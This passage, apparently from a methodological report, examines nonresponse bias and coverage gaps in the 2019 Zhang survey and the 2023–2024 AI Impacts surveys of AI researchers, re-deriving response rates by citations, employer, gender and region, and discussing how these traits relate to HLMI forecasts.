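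The governance and migration papers give a response rate of 17%, or 524 of 3,030 people, including the 2016 participants. The forecasting paper gives 20%, or 524 of the 2,652 conference authors alone, and reports another 84 responses from the 352 people who had taken part in 2016. These accounts conflict over whether the 524 include the 84. If they do, only 440 conference authors responded, which is 17% of them. If they don't, there were 608 responders in all, and the overall rate was 20%.

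The calculations below use 17%. Using 20% would raise most groups' rates by two or three points but barely change the differences between them. The team does not mention bounced emails, so both figures are shares of everyone contacted, and AI Impacts' method of counting might give slightly higher rates.

### The traits of 446 nonresponders

The team randomly sampled 446 nonresponders, about a fifth of the total, and collected facts about them and all 524 responders from public online sources.

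| Trait | Responders (524) | Nonresponders (446) | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 91% | 89% | +1 (2) |
| Currently doctoral students | 33% | 20% | +12 (3) |
| Work in academia | 80% | 68% | +12 (3) |
| Work in industry | 35% | 36% | −1 (3) |
| Work in North America | 54% | 59% | −5 (3) |
| Work in Europe | 33% | 28% | +5 (3) |
| Undergraduate study in Asia | 39% | 43% | −4 (3) |
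| Year of first degree (mean) | 2009.0 | 2007.6 | +1.3 (0.5) |
| Logarithm of citations (mean) | 6.26 | 6.75 | −0.49 (0.12) |
| h-index (mean) | 14.4 | 19.7 | −5.3 (1.1) |

Some differences do not match the columns exactly because the team rounded them separately.

Four of the differences, those in doctoral study, academic work, citations and h-index, stayed significant after a Holm correction, which sets a stricter threshold when a team runs many tests at once. Each is about 0.3 standard deviations, slightly larger than the gaps in the 2016 check. When the citation figures are converted back from logarithms, the typical responder had about 520 citations and the typical nonresponder about 850. The responder's count is 39% lower, the same proportion as in 2016.

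The shares in the table imply that about 20% of academics responded, compared with 12% of people outside academia. Of the 524 responders, 80%, or about 419 people, worked in academia. If 68% of the 2,506 nonresponders did too, that is about 1,704 people, so 419 of 2,123 academics responded. The same method gives response rates of 26% for doctoral students and 15% for other researchers.

About 18% of men and about 15% of everyone else responded, a much smaller gap than in 2016, when the rates were roughly 23% and 13%. The standard error on the difference in shares is two points, so the 2019 gap could easily be due to chance.

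The table above omits the region where people took their doctorates, because the published labels for Europe and North America look swapped. Under those labels, 59% of nonresponders' doctorates were from Europe, although only 26% had been undergraduates there and 28% worked there. Swapping the two labels makes the figures consistent with where people worked.

### How to read the regression

Many of these traits overlap. A doctoral student usually has few citations and works at a university, so a simple comparison cannot separate the effect of being a student from the effects of the other two traits. The team ran a multiple regression on all 970 people, with 18 predictors, to estimate how the chance of responding changes with one trait while the other traits in the model stay the same.

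Two traits remained significant. The coefficient for the h-index was −0.083 (standard error 0.026, 95% confidence interval about −0.13 to −0.03), and the coefficient for working in academia was 0.069 (standard error 0.017, 95% confidence interval about 0.04 to 0.10).

The published table does not state the units, but the coefficients almost certainly describe a change of one standard deviation in each trait. If the h-index coefficient described a change of one point, each extra point would lower the chance of being a responder by eight percentage points, and someone with an h-index of 25 would have almost no chance of answering. The model's intercept is 0.540, which is 524 divided by 970, as happens when every trait is measured from its own average. The standard errors are also about the size they would be if the team had divided each trait by its standard deviation.

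The h-index had a standard deviation of roughly 16, so a researcher with an h-index of 33 was about eight percentage points less likely to respond than a similar researcher with the average of 17. Being in academia is a yes-or-no trait with a standard deviation of about 0.44, so it was associated with a response probability about 16 percentage points higher (0.069 ÷ 0.44).

These are still not differences in response rates, because responders make up 54% of the 970 people but only 17% of everyone contacted. Each sampled nonresponder represents about 5.6 people. With that weighting, the academic gap in response rates is 20% against 12%, the same as in the simple comparison, so the other traits do not explain it. The response rate falls from 17% at the average h-index to 13% at an h-index of 33. If this linear trend continued, the rate would be about 10% at an h-index of 50, but the team did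 not publish response rates for the most eminent researchers.

The h-index coefficient of −0.083 compares researchers with the same number of citations, because the model also includes the logarithm of citations, which has a small positive coefficient (0.022, with a standard error of 0.028). In practice h-index and citations rise together, and a researcher one standard deviation above average on both would have a response rate of about 14%.

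Overlap also explains why current doctoral study was no longer significant (0.033, standard error 0.019). Students responded more often, but their low h-indexes and university posts account for much of this difference in the model.

### More academics without fewer industry researchers

People with industry jobs made up 35% of responders and 36% of nonresponders, so they responded at about the same rate as everyone else. The regression has a variable for academia but none for industry, so it compares academics with everyone who has no academic post. Its result for academia therefore doesn't show that industry researchers were less willing to respond.

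Both results are possible because, as in 2016, some people counted in both academia and industry. The two shares add up to 115% among responders and 104% among nonresponders, so at least 15% of responders and at least 4% of nonresponders had both kinds of post. If everyone had at least one kind, people who worked only in industry would be 20% of responders and 32% of nonresponders. Their response rate would be 12%, compared with about 44% for people with both kinds of post.

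That last figure is suspiciously high. Some of it may be real, for instance if doctoral students with company internships were especially willing to answer. But the coders may also have found second affiliations more often for responders, perhaps because responders' web pages were more complete, and this would explain part of the academic gap. The papers do not report how many people had both kinds of post, which would help to settle this.

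### Whether the bias is "concerning"

In the governance paper, Zhang and colleagues report the lower h-indexes and the larger share of academics among responders, then conclude that "we do not see evidence of concerning levels of response bias". The other two papers contain nearly the same sentence. None of the three papers defines how much bias would be concerning.

The regression's overall test rejects the hypothesis that responders and nonresponders have the same traits (p < 0.001). The verdict can therefore only mean that the imbalance is too small to matter, and there is a good case for that. The traits together account for about 7% of the variation in who responded. Academics are 80% of responders and about 70% of everyone contacted, so the result for a question on which academics and others differed by 20 percentage points would be off by only two points. If the h-index had a correlation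 of 0.3 with the answer to an evenly divided yes-or-no question, the result would shift by just under four points, compared with about three for career length in 2016.

Gender was related to opinions but caused almost no bias. Men rated the importance of the survey's AI governance issues 0.28 points lower than others did, on a scale from 0 to 3. Men's share of responders is within about two percentage points of their share of nonresponders, so the imbalance shifts the average rating by less than 0.01.

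The team also defends the survey by saying that it had more responders and a higher response rate than other surveys of AI researchers they had reviewed. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the response rates of 21% in the 2016 survey and 31% in Müller and Bostrom's, both of which the governance paper cites. Even a higher response rate would not show that the bias was small.

The argument against the verdict is that people outside academia and people with high h-indexes were the least likely to respond. Much of the interest in such surveys is in what researchers at the leading companies and the most influential scientists think. Only about 105 of the 524 responders had no academic post, and even fewer of them answered any given question because the survey showed each person a random selection. For example, 19 industry researchers rated how far they trusted OpenAI to act in the public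 interest, compared with 92 academics.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their sampling frame, a list of conference authors, may underweight industry researchers who work on products and publish less. Nonresponse also reduces the share of people who work only in industry.

In a short version of the governance paper published in 2022, Zhang and colleagues list responders' lower h-indexes and the larger share of academics among them as limitations that future surveys could address. They leave out the reassuring sentence, which makes this the better summary. That reassurance is reasonable, as far as these traits go, for percentages that describe conference authors as a whole, but it does not justify treating the same percentages as the views of industry researchers or of the field's most cited people.

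### Governance, forecasts and migration

The same check applies to all three papers, but the effect of an academic skew depends on the question. It probably matters least for the HLMI forecasts, where everyone was asked about the same future event. Working in academia did not predict when responders expected HLMI. Responders who had been undergraduates in Asia expected it sooner than those who had been undergraduates in North America, though Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues warn that this result would not survive a correction for multiple tests. Even if the difference is real, correcting for it would move the survey's median date of 2060 earlier by less than a year, because people who studied in Asia are 39% of responders and about 42% of everyone contacted.

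The forecasting paper also follows up the 2016 participants, among whom the regional imbalance was larger. Of those who answered again in 2019, 14% had studied in Asia as undergraduates, compared with 29% of those who did not answer. With 84 responses from 352 people, this implies response rates of about 13% for those who had studied in Asia and 28% for the others. In a regression that included the other traits, no single trait was significant, but together they still predicted who answered. The regression table lists 472 people, although the team says it invited 352.

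Some governance questions depend on where a person works. The survey asked what people would do if their own organisation decided to research lethal autonomous weapons, and 31% said they would resign or threaten to. For most responders that organisation is a university. If 35% of academics and 15% of others gave that answer, the overall figure would be only two points too high, but about twice the share among people outside universities, whose employers include the companies most likely to face such a decision.

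The skew probably matters most for the migration questions, because they are about people's own careers. The survey asked people which countries they had a greater than 25% chance of moving to for work or study within three years. Doctoral students will often have to look for a new post in that time, while professors and settled employees may not. Doctoral students are 33% of responders but about 22% of everyone contacted.

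Among responders living in the United States, 37% named no country that they were likely to move to. If doctoral students were 30 percentage points less likely than others to plan to stay, and the imbalance were the same among US residents, the corrected figure would be about 40%. The main finding, that most of these researchers would consider moving, would still hold. Readers cannot make this correction because Zwetsloot and colleagues break the answers down by where people lived and studied, but do not separate students from established researchers. They suggest that later research should follow how migration preferences change over a career, and note that an academic skew seems common in surveys of AI talent.

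### The questions sent again in March 2020

The comparison of traits covers all 524 responders, but the main HLMI forecast uses answers from 296, or 56% of the responders and 11% of the conference authors contacted. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues excluded 214 people who had not answered the forecasting questions, 12 whose probabilities did not increase over time as they should, and two who had typed unintelligible text.

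Part of this loss may come from a technical error. Some people received a version of the survey with questions missing, and the team sent a corrected version, which people completed between 10 and 14 March 2020. The paper does not name the missing questions. The governance and migration papers date their answers to September and October 2019 and do not mention a second mailing, so the error probably affected the forecasting questions, including the one on HLMI.

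Anyone affected had to respond twice to be included in the forecast, first in the autumn and then about five months later, when they had a few days to reply. If 20% of a group responded the first time and half of those responded again, the forecasts would come from 10% of the group. People who found the forecasting questions interesting may have been more likely to return, and this time anyone who remembered the survey would have known its subject even if the invitation was vague.

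The description of the sample leaves out how many people received the faulty version, how many received the corrected one and how many answered it. The table of traits covers the 524 as one group, so it cannot show whether people who gave forecasts differed from those who did not. The 214 exclusions include both people who never saw the questions and people who saw them and skipped them.

The possible error from this step follows the same formula as other nonresponse bias. Suppose 40% of the 296 expected HLMI before 2050, and 25% of the other 228 responders would have said the same. The share among all 524 would then be 33.5%, so the published figure would be 6.5 points too high. This error would be in addition to any bias from the people who never responded.

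This second step would be easier to check than the first, because the people who gave no forecast had already answered other questions. The governance paper has ratings of trust in institutions from 434 people. If both papers count the same 524 responders, at least 124 of the 214 who gave no forecast must be among those 434. The team could compare these people's opinions about AI companies and governments with those of the forecasters. Such opinions are closer to the subject of the survey than an h-index is. Outsiders cannot make this comparison, because the team promised responders privacy and has not released the individual answers.

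## The 2023 and 2024 AI Impacts surveys: response rates group by group

AI Impacts compared responders with nonresponders for the second time in its 2023 survey, for which it invited eleven times as many people as in 2016. Grace and colleagues report the results in one appendix paragraph, as four percentages with no table. The wording used for two of the percentages changed between the preprint and the journal version.

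### From names to answers

The team started with everyone who had published in 2022 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the journal JMLR. It looked for their email addresses in those papers, in other AI papers and elsewhere.

| Stage | People remaining | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Names collected | about 21,800 | |
| Email address found | 20,066 | about 1,730 |
| Address worked | 18,459 | 1,607 |
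| Opened the survey | 3,270 | 15,189 |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 | 492 |
| Finished | 2,650 | 128 |

About 3,340 people, or 15% of the names, were lost from the sample before they had a chance to refuse, which is more people than answered the survey.

These losses were probably uneven. The papers were nine to 21 months old when the main invitations went out in October 2023. A doctoral student who had since graduated and joined a company may have lost the university address printed on the paper, while a professor in the same post would still have hers. This is a guess, because the team published no data on the traits of the people it could not reach.

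Some people counted as nonresponders may never have seen the invitation, for instance because a university kept an old account open or a spam filter caught the message. If this happened with 2,000 of the 18,459 addresses, the response rate among people who could have seen the email would be about 17% instead of 15%.

Of the nonresponders, 97% never opened the survey, so they had only the emails to judge it by. The emails described the subject as "the future of AI progress", named some of the researchers and their institutions, and offered a payment.

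The team first tested the payment by offering $50 to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money responded substantially more often, so the team extended the offer to everyone. Most people received their invitation on 15 October and had until 24 October to answer, with four reminders in between, whereas the 2016 survey stayed open for eight weeks. Anyone who was away for those nine days probably counts as a nonresponder.

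Payment can raise the overall response rate while making the responders less representative. Fifty dollars is worth more to a doctoral student than to a well-paid engineer, and the payment service could not send rewards to some countries, where recipients could only donate the money to charity. This might help explain which groups responded least, but Grace and colleagues do not report the effect of payment by group.

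The survey team defends the 15% response rate as typical for a large expert survey. They cite a 2003 analysis by Michael Hamilton, which found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys and an expected rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. By that standard, 15% is reasonably good for a survey of this size.

### The people the team looked up

Grace and colleagues drew random samples of 369 responders and 589 nonresponders. They compared the two groups by gender, region, the year they began a doctorate, citations, and whether they worked in industry or academia, using what they call "our best guesses from available public data". They do not list the sources or report how many people they failed to trace.

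The paper's charts suggest how often the team found data on responders. The chart that divides HLMI forecasts by citation count covers 229 people, and the one that divides them by time in the field covers 208. About 62% of all responders gave a usable HLMI forecast, which would be roughly 228 of the 369 responders the team looked up. If the charts use the same 369 people, the team found citation counts for nearly all of them and career dates for about nine in ten. There is no similar evidence for nonresponders, who were harder to trace in 2016.

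It is also unclear whether the 589 nonresponders include people whose invitations bounced. If the team drew them from all the addresses it had found, about 55 of them never received an invitation.

The team looked up every responder in 2016 but only 13% of responders and less than 4% of nonresponders in 2023, so the 2023 figures for both groups are subject to sampling error.

### How to compute a relative response rate

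The 2016 table gave each group's share of responders and of nonresponders. The 2023 results are relative response rates, which compare a group's response rate with that of everyone invited:

relative response rate = group's response rate ÷ overall response rate

The team had not looked up all 18,459 people, so it had to estimate each group's response rate from the samples. Suppose that women are 6.6% of responders and 10% of nonresponders, and that 15% of people respond. Out of 10,000 invited people, 99 of the 1,500 responders and 850 of the 8,500 nonresponders are women. So 99 of the 949 women responded, or 10.4%. Dividing that by the overall rate of 15% gives a relative response rate of 70%.

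The same calculation for 2016 gives women a relative response rate of 60%, since they were 5.4% of responders and 10.0% of nonresponders. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 30.5% of responders and 34.3% of nonresponders, which gives a relative rate of 91%. The gaps are similar in percentage points, at 4.6 and 3.8, but the relative rates are very different because women were a much smaller group.

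Readers need the size of each group to convert the 2023 figures back into shares, but Grace and colleagues say only that women were around one in ten of both responders and nonresponders. They also give no p-values, and no figures for people whose traits they could not find or for groups that responded at close to the average rate.

### One set of figures, two descriptions

In the January 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues compare all four groups with the "base rate", meaning the overall response rate. People in industry were 61% as likely to respond as people overall, women 66%, people with at least 1,000 citations 69%, and people in Asia 84%.

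The journal version has the same four numbers, but Grace and colleagues write that people who worked in industry were "61% as common among respondents as non-respondents", and they describe the 66% for women in the same way. This is a different quantity, the group's share of responders divided by its share of nonresponders. In the example above, that ratio is 66% and the relative response rate is 70%. For citations and Asia, they kept the comparison with the base rate. The AI Impacts FAQ still gives women's participation as about 66% of the base rate.

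| Group | Published figure | Response rate if the figure is relative to the base rate | Response rate if the figure is a ratio of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in industry | 61% | 9.2% | 9.8% |
| Women | 66% | 9.9% | 10.5% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 69% | 10.4% | 10.9% |
| Asia | 84% | 12.6% | 13.0% |

The choice changes each rate by little more than half a percentage point, because when only 15% of people respond, a group's share of nonresponders is close to its share of all invited people. It would matter much more in a survey with a 50% response rate, where a group whose share of responders was 61% of its share of nonresponders would have a response rate 76% of the base rate. The calculations below treat all four figures as relative to the base rate.

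The label for Asia is also ambiguous. Both versions of the paper refer to people "in Asia", while AI Impacts refers to people who did their undergraduate study there. The undergraduate definition is more likely, because the team had used it in 2016 and the paper analyses HLMI forecasts by undergraduate region.

### How precise the four figures are

The figure for women is based on very few people. If women were 10% of the sampled nonresponders, the sample included about 59 women who didn't respond, and a ratio of 66% implies about 24 who did. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is then about 40% to 105%, so these data alone cannot rule out that women responded as often as men. The similar gap in 2016 makes a real difference more likely.

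The figure for Asia is better established. Among responders who gave both an HLMI forecast and an undergraduate region, 39% (624 of 1,609) had studied in Asia. With a relative response rate of 84%, this implies that people who had studied in Asia were about 46% of everyone invited and 47% or 48% of nonresponders. A gap of nearly nine points between samples of 369 and 589 has a p-value of about 0.01. The calculation is approximate because it combines participants' own answers with data the team looked up, but it suggests that the regional gap was larger in 2023 than in 2016, when it was 3.8 points and could have been due to chance.

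The paper does not report what share of people worked in industry. If 30% of nonresponders did, then about 18% of responders did too, and the gap is about four times its standard error, which chance would almost never produce. This finding is new, since industry researchers responded to the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues about as often as everyone else. The two teams may have classified people with both a university post and a company job differently, and Grace and colleagues do not explain how they classified them.

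### "Most groups responded at similar rates"

Grace and colleagues write in the abstract of the journal version that "most groups responded at similar rates", and in the appendix they say they found no evidence of strong participation bias. But for four of the five traits they compared, they report a group that responded noticeably less often than average. They give no figure for the fifth, the year people began a doctorate, although it had shown the clearest gap in 2016. That gap was presumably not the largest in 2023, because they describe the industry gap as the most substantial.

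The table below fills in the other side of each comparison in the summary. The share for women comes from the paper, and the share for Asia comes from the estimate above. The shares for industry and for highly cited researchers are assumptions.

| Group | Share of people invited | Group's response rate | Everyone else's response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in industry | 30% (assumed) | 9.2% | 17.6% |
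| Women | 10% | 9.9% | 15.6% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 25% (assumed) | 10.4% | 16.6% |
| Asia | 46% (estimated) | 12.6% | 17.1% |

Men, academics, less cited researchers and people from outside Asia all responded at rates within three percentage points of the overall 15%. If these count as groups, most groups were close to the average. This is partly because a group that makes up 90% of the list largely determines the average, so its rate cannot be far from it. Under the assumptions in the table, people outside industry were nearly twice as likely to respond as people in industry, and a comparison with the average partly hides this.

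The 84% for Asia, which looks like the mildest exception, has the same problem. People who had studied in Asia were nearly half of those invited, so their low response rate pulled down the average the team compared them with. They were only about 74% as likely to respond as everyone else.

Women, industry staff and researchers with at least 1,000 citations each responded about a third less often than average, and people who had studied in Asia about a sixth less often. Grace and colleagues list these differences in the appendix, but many readers will read only the abstract, so a summary that included them would be more informative.

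The conclusion that the bias is not large is still reasonable for averages over the whole list. If industry staff were 30% of the people invited and 18% of responders, the average would be off by just over two points on a question where they differed from others by 20 percentage points. For women the error would be less than one point. Most of the traits were also not significantly related to answers about HLMI.

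The four gaps may overlap. People with 1,000 citations are usually well into their careers, and some have moved to companies, so the low response rates for industry and for highly cited researchers may partly come from the same people. Zhang and colleagues used a regression to separate such traits in 2019, but the 2023 paper does not include a similar analysis.

A few very famous researchers could distort the averages from 2016, but they can't distort a comparison based on a threshold of 1,000 citations. The threshold does, however, group someone with 1,100 citations with someone with 100,000. If response rates kept falling as citations rose past 1,000, the field's most influential researchers would be much rarer among responders than the 69% suggests. The published figures don't show whether response rates kept falling.

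### Traits that needed no searching

The team already had some information about nonresponders. It had built the list from publications, so it could have known the venue, number of papers and position in the author list for each of the 18,459 people. Many of the email addresses would also have shown whether a person had a university or company account. Comparing responders with nonresponders on these traits would have covered everyone, with no sampling error and little guesswork.

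Grace and colleagues report that, of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 1,895 had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two conferences covered by the earlier surveys, and 1,375 had published only at the four new venues. The paper does not give the number invited from each group, so readers cannot calculate response rates by venue.

The missing number can be roughly estimated from the 2022 survey, for which the team contacted about 4,270 people, a random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2021. The two conferences together therefore had about 8,500 authors the team could contact. If the number was the same a year later, 22% of their authors opened the 2023 survey, compared with 14% of the people from the new venues. If it grew by a quarter, which is plausible in a fast-growing field, both rates were 18%.

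If authors from the venues added in 2023 were less willing to respond than NeurIPS and ICML authors, their addition could explain part of the fall in the response rate from 17% in 2022 to 15% in 2023. The NeurIPS and ICML authors who answered in 2023 had opinions very similar to those of all responders, but this comparison leaves out nonresponders.

### The December 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran the survey for a fourth time in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the team emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses (10%) and analysed 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' web page *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this the largest survey of AI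 researchers at the time, but also lists 2,778 responders for 2023.

The 10% may not be comparable with the 15% from 2023, which excludes bounced emails, because Portfolio does not mention bounces. If the 19,874 addresses include some that bounced, the 10% should be compared with 13.8% for 2023, which is 2,778 divided by all 20,066 addresses. If 8% bounced, as in 2023, the 2024 response rate excluding bounces was about 11%. In each of these comparisons, the rate fell by between a fifth and a third.

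The team removed 472 people, or 23% of those who responded, because they had been invited by mistake. The nonresponders probably include many mistaken invitations too, but the team could not check people who did not answer. If 23% of all invitations went to the wrong people, the response rate among the intended researchers was also about 10%. The share would be higher if people outside the field were less interested in responding, and at 35% the response rate would be about 12%. Portfolio does not explain how the mistakes arose, but a search for an author's address may have found someone else with the same name.

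Mistaken invitations would also affect any comparison with nonresponders. If the responders were all genuine authors but the sample of nonresponders included people from outside the field, the nonresponders' citation counts would appear too low. This would hide at least part of the usual pattern, in which nonresponders are more cited. To avoid this, the team would have to confirm that each sampled nonresponder had published at one of the six venues, which it could do from the conference proceedings.

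Neither Portfolio nor AI Impacts mentions a comparison of responders with nonresponders for the 2024 survey. In its FAQ, written before the results came out, AI Impacts describes only a link for explaining why one was declining, and very few people used it.

The 2023 comparison is a better guide to 2024 than the 2016 comparison was to 2022, because the two later surveys used the same venues and were only 14 months apart. But it cannot show who accounts for the fall in the response rate. Fewer responses from people in industry could not explain all of it. If they were 30% of the list in 2023 and responded at 9.2%, they contributed about 2.8 points of the 15% response rate, so the rate would have fallen only to about 12% even if none of them had responded in 2024.

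Researchers' answers about risk became more pessimistic between the two surveys, so it matters who stopped responding. In 2024, 51% of the people who answered one of the three questions about human extinction or permanent disempowerment gave it at least a 10% chance, compared with about 47% in 2023 when the same three questions are pooled. Of every 1,000 people invited in 2023, about 150 responded, or roughly 70 who gave at least 10% and 80 who gave less. Of every 1,000 invited in 2024, about 103 responded, or roughly 53 who gave at least 10% and 50 who gave less.

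Even if no one's opinion had changed, the whole increase could have come from the response rate falling by about a quarter among the more worried researchers and by a little over a third among the others, which is not a large difference. The increase could equally be a real change of opinion, since the responders' median date for HLMI also became earlier, moving from 2047 to 2042.

### Researchers at frontier companies

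Portfolio reports another limit that the 2024 survey team pointed out. Researchers at companies that develop the most advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are probably underrepresented because these companies have published less and less at the six venues in recent years.

This coverage gap arises before anyone receives an invitation. To appear on the 2024 list, a researcher needed a paper at one of the six venues in 2023. Someone who spent that year training a commercial model did not qualify if their employer kept the work secret or described it only on its own website.

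Such a gap can grow even while responders and nonresponders remain perfectly balanced. Suppose a field has 20,000 researchers, of whom 2,000 work at frontier companies. Everyone else publishes at the six venues each year, and exactly 10% of the people on the list respond, whatever their employer.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier staff on the list | 1,000 of 2,000 | 200 of 2,000 |
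| Other researchers on the list | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Frontier staff who respond | 100 | 20 |
| Frontier share of responders | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| Frontier share of nonresponders | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| Frontier share of the whole field | 10% | 10% |

In both years, responders and nonresponders have exactly the same mix of employers. A survey team comparing them on employer would find no bias in either year, even though the number of frontier responders fell by 80%.

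How much the gap matters depends on the question. The formula for nonresponse bias also applies to people missing from the list. In the later year, 1,800 of the 20,000 researchers (9%) are missing. If 60% of these frontier staff and 40% of everyone else held some opinion, the true share for the field would be 42%, but the survey would find about 40%. That two-point error is minor for estimating the average view of AI researchers.

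The same survey would be almost useless for learning the views of the people who build the most advanced systems. With 20 frontier responders, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question would be about 22 percentage points either way. In practice, if frontier staff responded as seldom as industry staff did in 2023, there would be only about a dozen responders. Most ESPAI questions would get fewer answers still, because they go to only a random part of the sample. Frontier staff who still publish may also differ from their colleagues, for example by working on topics that the company does not consider commercially sensitive.

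Weighting would not solve this, because it would only restore industry's share of the list. The extra weight would go to industry researchers who publish, many of whom work at companies that do not build frontier models.

Job changes narrow the gap slightly. A doctoral student who published in 2023 and joined a frontier company in 2024 was still on the list when the survey went out that December. But the team may have had only her old university address, and if that no longer worked, she was excluded along with everyone else whose email bounced.

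A team would need information from outside the list to measure the gap. Companies often name hundreds of contributors in their models' technical reports, and the team could check how many of them published at the six venues. It could also invite the others to take the survey and report their answers separately. The limitations section of the 2023 paper covers forecasting ability, participation and the change of venues but not the gap, although Zhang and colleagues had already raised a similar one.

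Portfolio presents the 2024 results alongside recent public warnings from current and former staff of frontier companies, to show that such fears are common among researchers more widely. The survey is useful for that purpose, subject to the doubts about who responded, but it includes too few frontier staff to show whether those who speak out are typical of their colleagues.

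## What the checks agree on, and whether these traits predict answers

Comparing responders with nonresponders can show which invited researchers tend not to respond, but it cannot identify researchers who were never on the list. Five surveys have included some kind of check. The table below lists all five and describes responders relative to nonresponders, so "fewer" means responders had fewer.

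| | 2012–13 survey (Müller and Bostrom) | ESPAI 2016 | 2019 survey (Zhang and colleagues) | Delphi panel (published 2020) | ESPAI 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 31% | 21% | 17% or 20% | 47% | 15% |
| Nonresponders examined | 28, of whom 3 replied | 399 | 446 | 17 (all of them) | 589 |
| Method | Asked again by personal email | Looked up online | Looked up online, with a regression | Looked up online | Looked up online |
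| Citations | Not compared | Fewer | Fewer, and lower h-indexes | Fewer, but could be chance | Fewer |
| Career stage | Not compared | Earlier | Earlier | Not compared | Compared, no figure published |
| Employer | Not compared | No figure for nonresponders | More academics, as many in industry | No clear difference | Fewer in industry |
| Women | Not compared | Fewer | Slightly fewer, could be chance | Not compared | Fewer |
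| Undergraduate study in Asia | Not compared | Slightly fewer, could be chance | Slightly fewer, could be chance | Not compared | Fewer |

### What recurs

The most consistent result is that highly cited researchers respond less often. In both 2016 and 2019, the typical responder had 39% fewer citations than the typical nonresponder. In 2023, people with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the overall rate. A rough conversion of the 2016 and 2019 averages, which assumes that the logarithms of citation counts follow a bell curve, implies that people with that many citations responded at about 83% of the overall rate in 2016 and 79% in 2019. The apparent decline to 69% could be chance, because the 2023 figure has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 53% to 89% if a quarter of the people invited had at least 1,000 citations.

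Responders were also earlier in their careers in both surveys that published a figure. One team counted years from the start of the doctorate and the other from the first degree, so the sizes of the gaps (2.5 and 1.3 years) are not comparable.

For women and for people who had studied in Asia, the evidence is stronger when the surveys are combined than in any one survey. The gap in women's share was 4.6 percentage points in 2016, about one point in 2019 and about four in 2023. An average that gives more weight to the more precise estimates is about three points, with a standard error of about one. The same method gives about five points for undergraduate study in Asia, with a standard error of just under two. Chance alone would produce either result well under 1% of the time. Both averages rely on estimated group sizes for 2023, because Grace and colleagues published only relative figures.

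Employer is the trait the surveys seem to disagree on, possibly because the 2019 and 2023 teams used different categories for people with both a company job and a university post. In 2019, people who worked only in industry responded at roughly 70% of the overall rate. If the 2023 team counted people with both posts as academics, its 61% figure would be for roughly the same group.

Another comparison only partly fits the pattern. Among the 2016 participants whom Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues contacted again in 2019, those who replied had almost the same average number of citations as those who did not (2,687 against 2,729) and had started their doctorates about a year earlier. The margin of error on the citation gap is nearly 2,000 either way, wide enough to include the gap found in 2016. The two groups differed more by region. Of those who replied, 28% had been undergraduates in the United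 States, compared with 15% of those who did not.

### Large surveys without a comparison

AI Impacts does not appear to have compared responders with nonresponders in 2022 or 2024, and O'Donovan and colleagues may not have done so in the largest survey either. According to AI Impacts, which runs the competing survey, O'Donovan and colleagues do not appear to report any effort to reduce or measure nonresponse bias, were not transparent about how they chose whom to invite, and seem to have excluded 20% of completed surveys.

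These three surveys received about 7,000 responses, nearly twice as many as the five surveys in the table combined. AI Impacts describes O'Donovan and colleagues' survey as 53% larger than its own 2023 round. At a response rate of 4%, that implies they invited roughly 100,000 people. The size of the list would not have made a check harder, since a random sample of a few hundred people would have been enough.

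With a 4% response rate, nonresponders are 96% of the people invited, compared with 85% in the 2023 ESPAI. If responders and nonresponders differ by the same amount in both surveys, the bias would be only 13% larger with the lower rate. But the few who answer may be more unusual than the responders to a survey that pays people and sends them four reminders. A comparison of traits could have provided some evidence on that.

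Results from surveys like these often circulate without any information about nonresponders. In the 2023 paper, Grace and colleagues compare their findings with a survey of computational linguists in which 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They report that 327 people took part, about 5% of the target population of 6,323. They also cite a survey of 216 computer science professors but give no response rate. They don't mention whether responders resembled nonresponders in either survey.

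Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a more recent survey in November 2026. More than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI systems. The article's headline and summary don't give the survey's name or response rate, both of which matter for a claim about a majority. Suppose that 10% of the people invited responded and 52% of them held this view. There would be no majority among everyone invited if fewer than 49.8% of nonresponders agreed, just over two points below the figure for responders.

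### Which traits predict HLMI dates

Differences in traits between responders and nonresponders distort a result only if those traits are related to the answers. Survey teams can test this using only the responders, whose traits and answers they already have.

For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues ran a regression that predicts the log of the number of years until each respondent expected a 50% chance of HLMI. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues ran a similar regression for 2019, with a somewhat less demanding definition of HLMI. The table below gives the coefficients as percentage changes in the number of years, with the other traits in each model held constant.

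| Trait | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men (2019: women and others) | 22% shorter | 31% shorter |
| More citations | 10% shorter | 9% longer |
| Longer career | 10% longer | 7% shorter |
| Academic post | Not tested | 19% longer |
| Undergraduate study in Asia compared with North America | **65% shorter** | **39% shorter** |

Only the figures in bold are statistically significant, and the 2019 one would not be after correcting for the number of tests. The 2016 figures for citations and career length are for a one-standard-deviation increase, and the 2019 figures probably are too. On both traits the two surveys point in opposite directions, as one would expect if neither trait had much effect. In 2023, Grace and colleagues again found no significant relationship between HLMI dates and either citations or time in the field. They divided about 200 people into four groups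 for each comparison, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

It is less clear whether gender predicts answers. Women expected HLMI sooner in both surveys, but there were so few of them that the 2016 result is compatible with anything from a 64% shorter wait to a 68% longer one.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues write that people who had studied in Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those who had studied in North America. They seem to have read the coefficient of −0.495 directly as a percentage. Because the model predicts the logarithm of the waiting time, the coefficient multiplies the waiting time by e^−0.495, or 0.61, which makes it 39% shorter.

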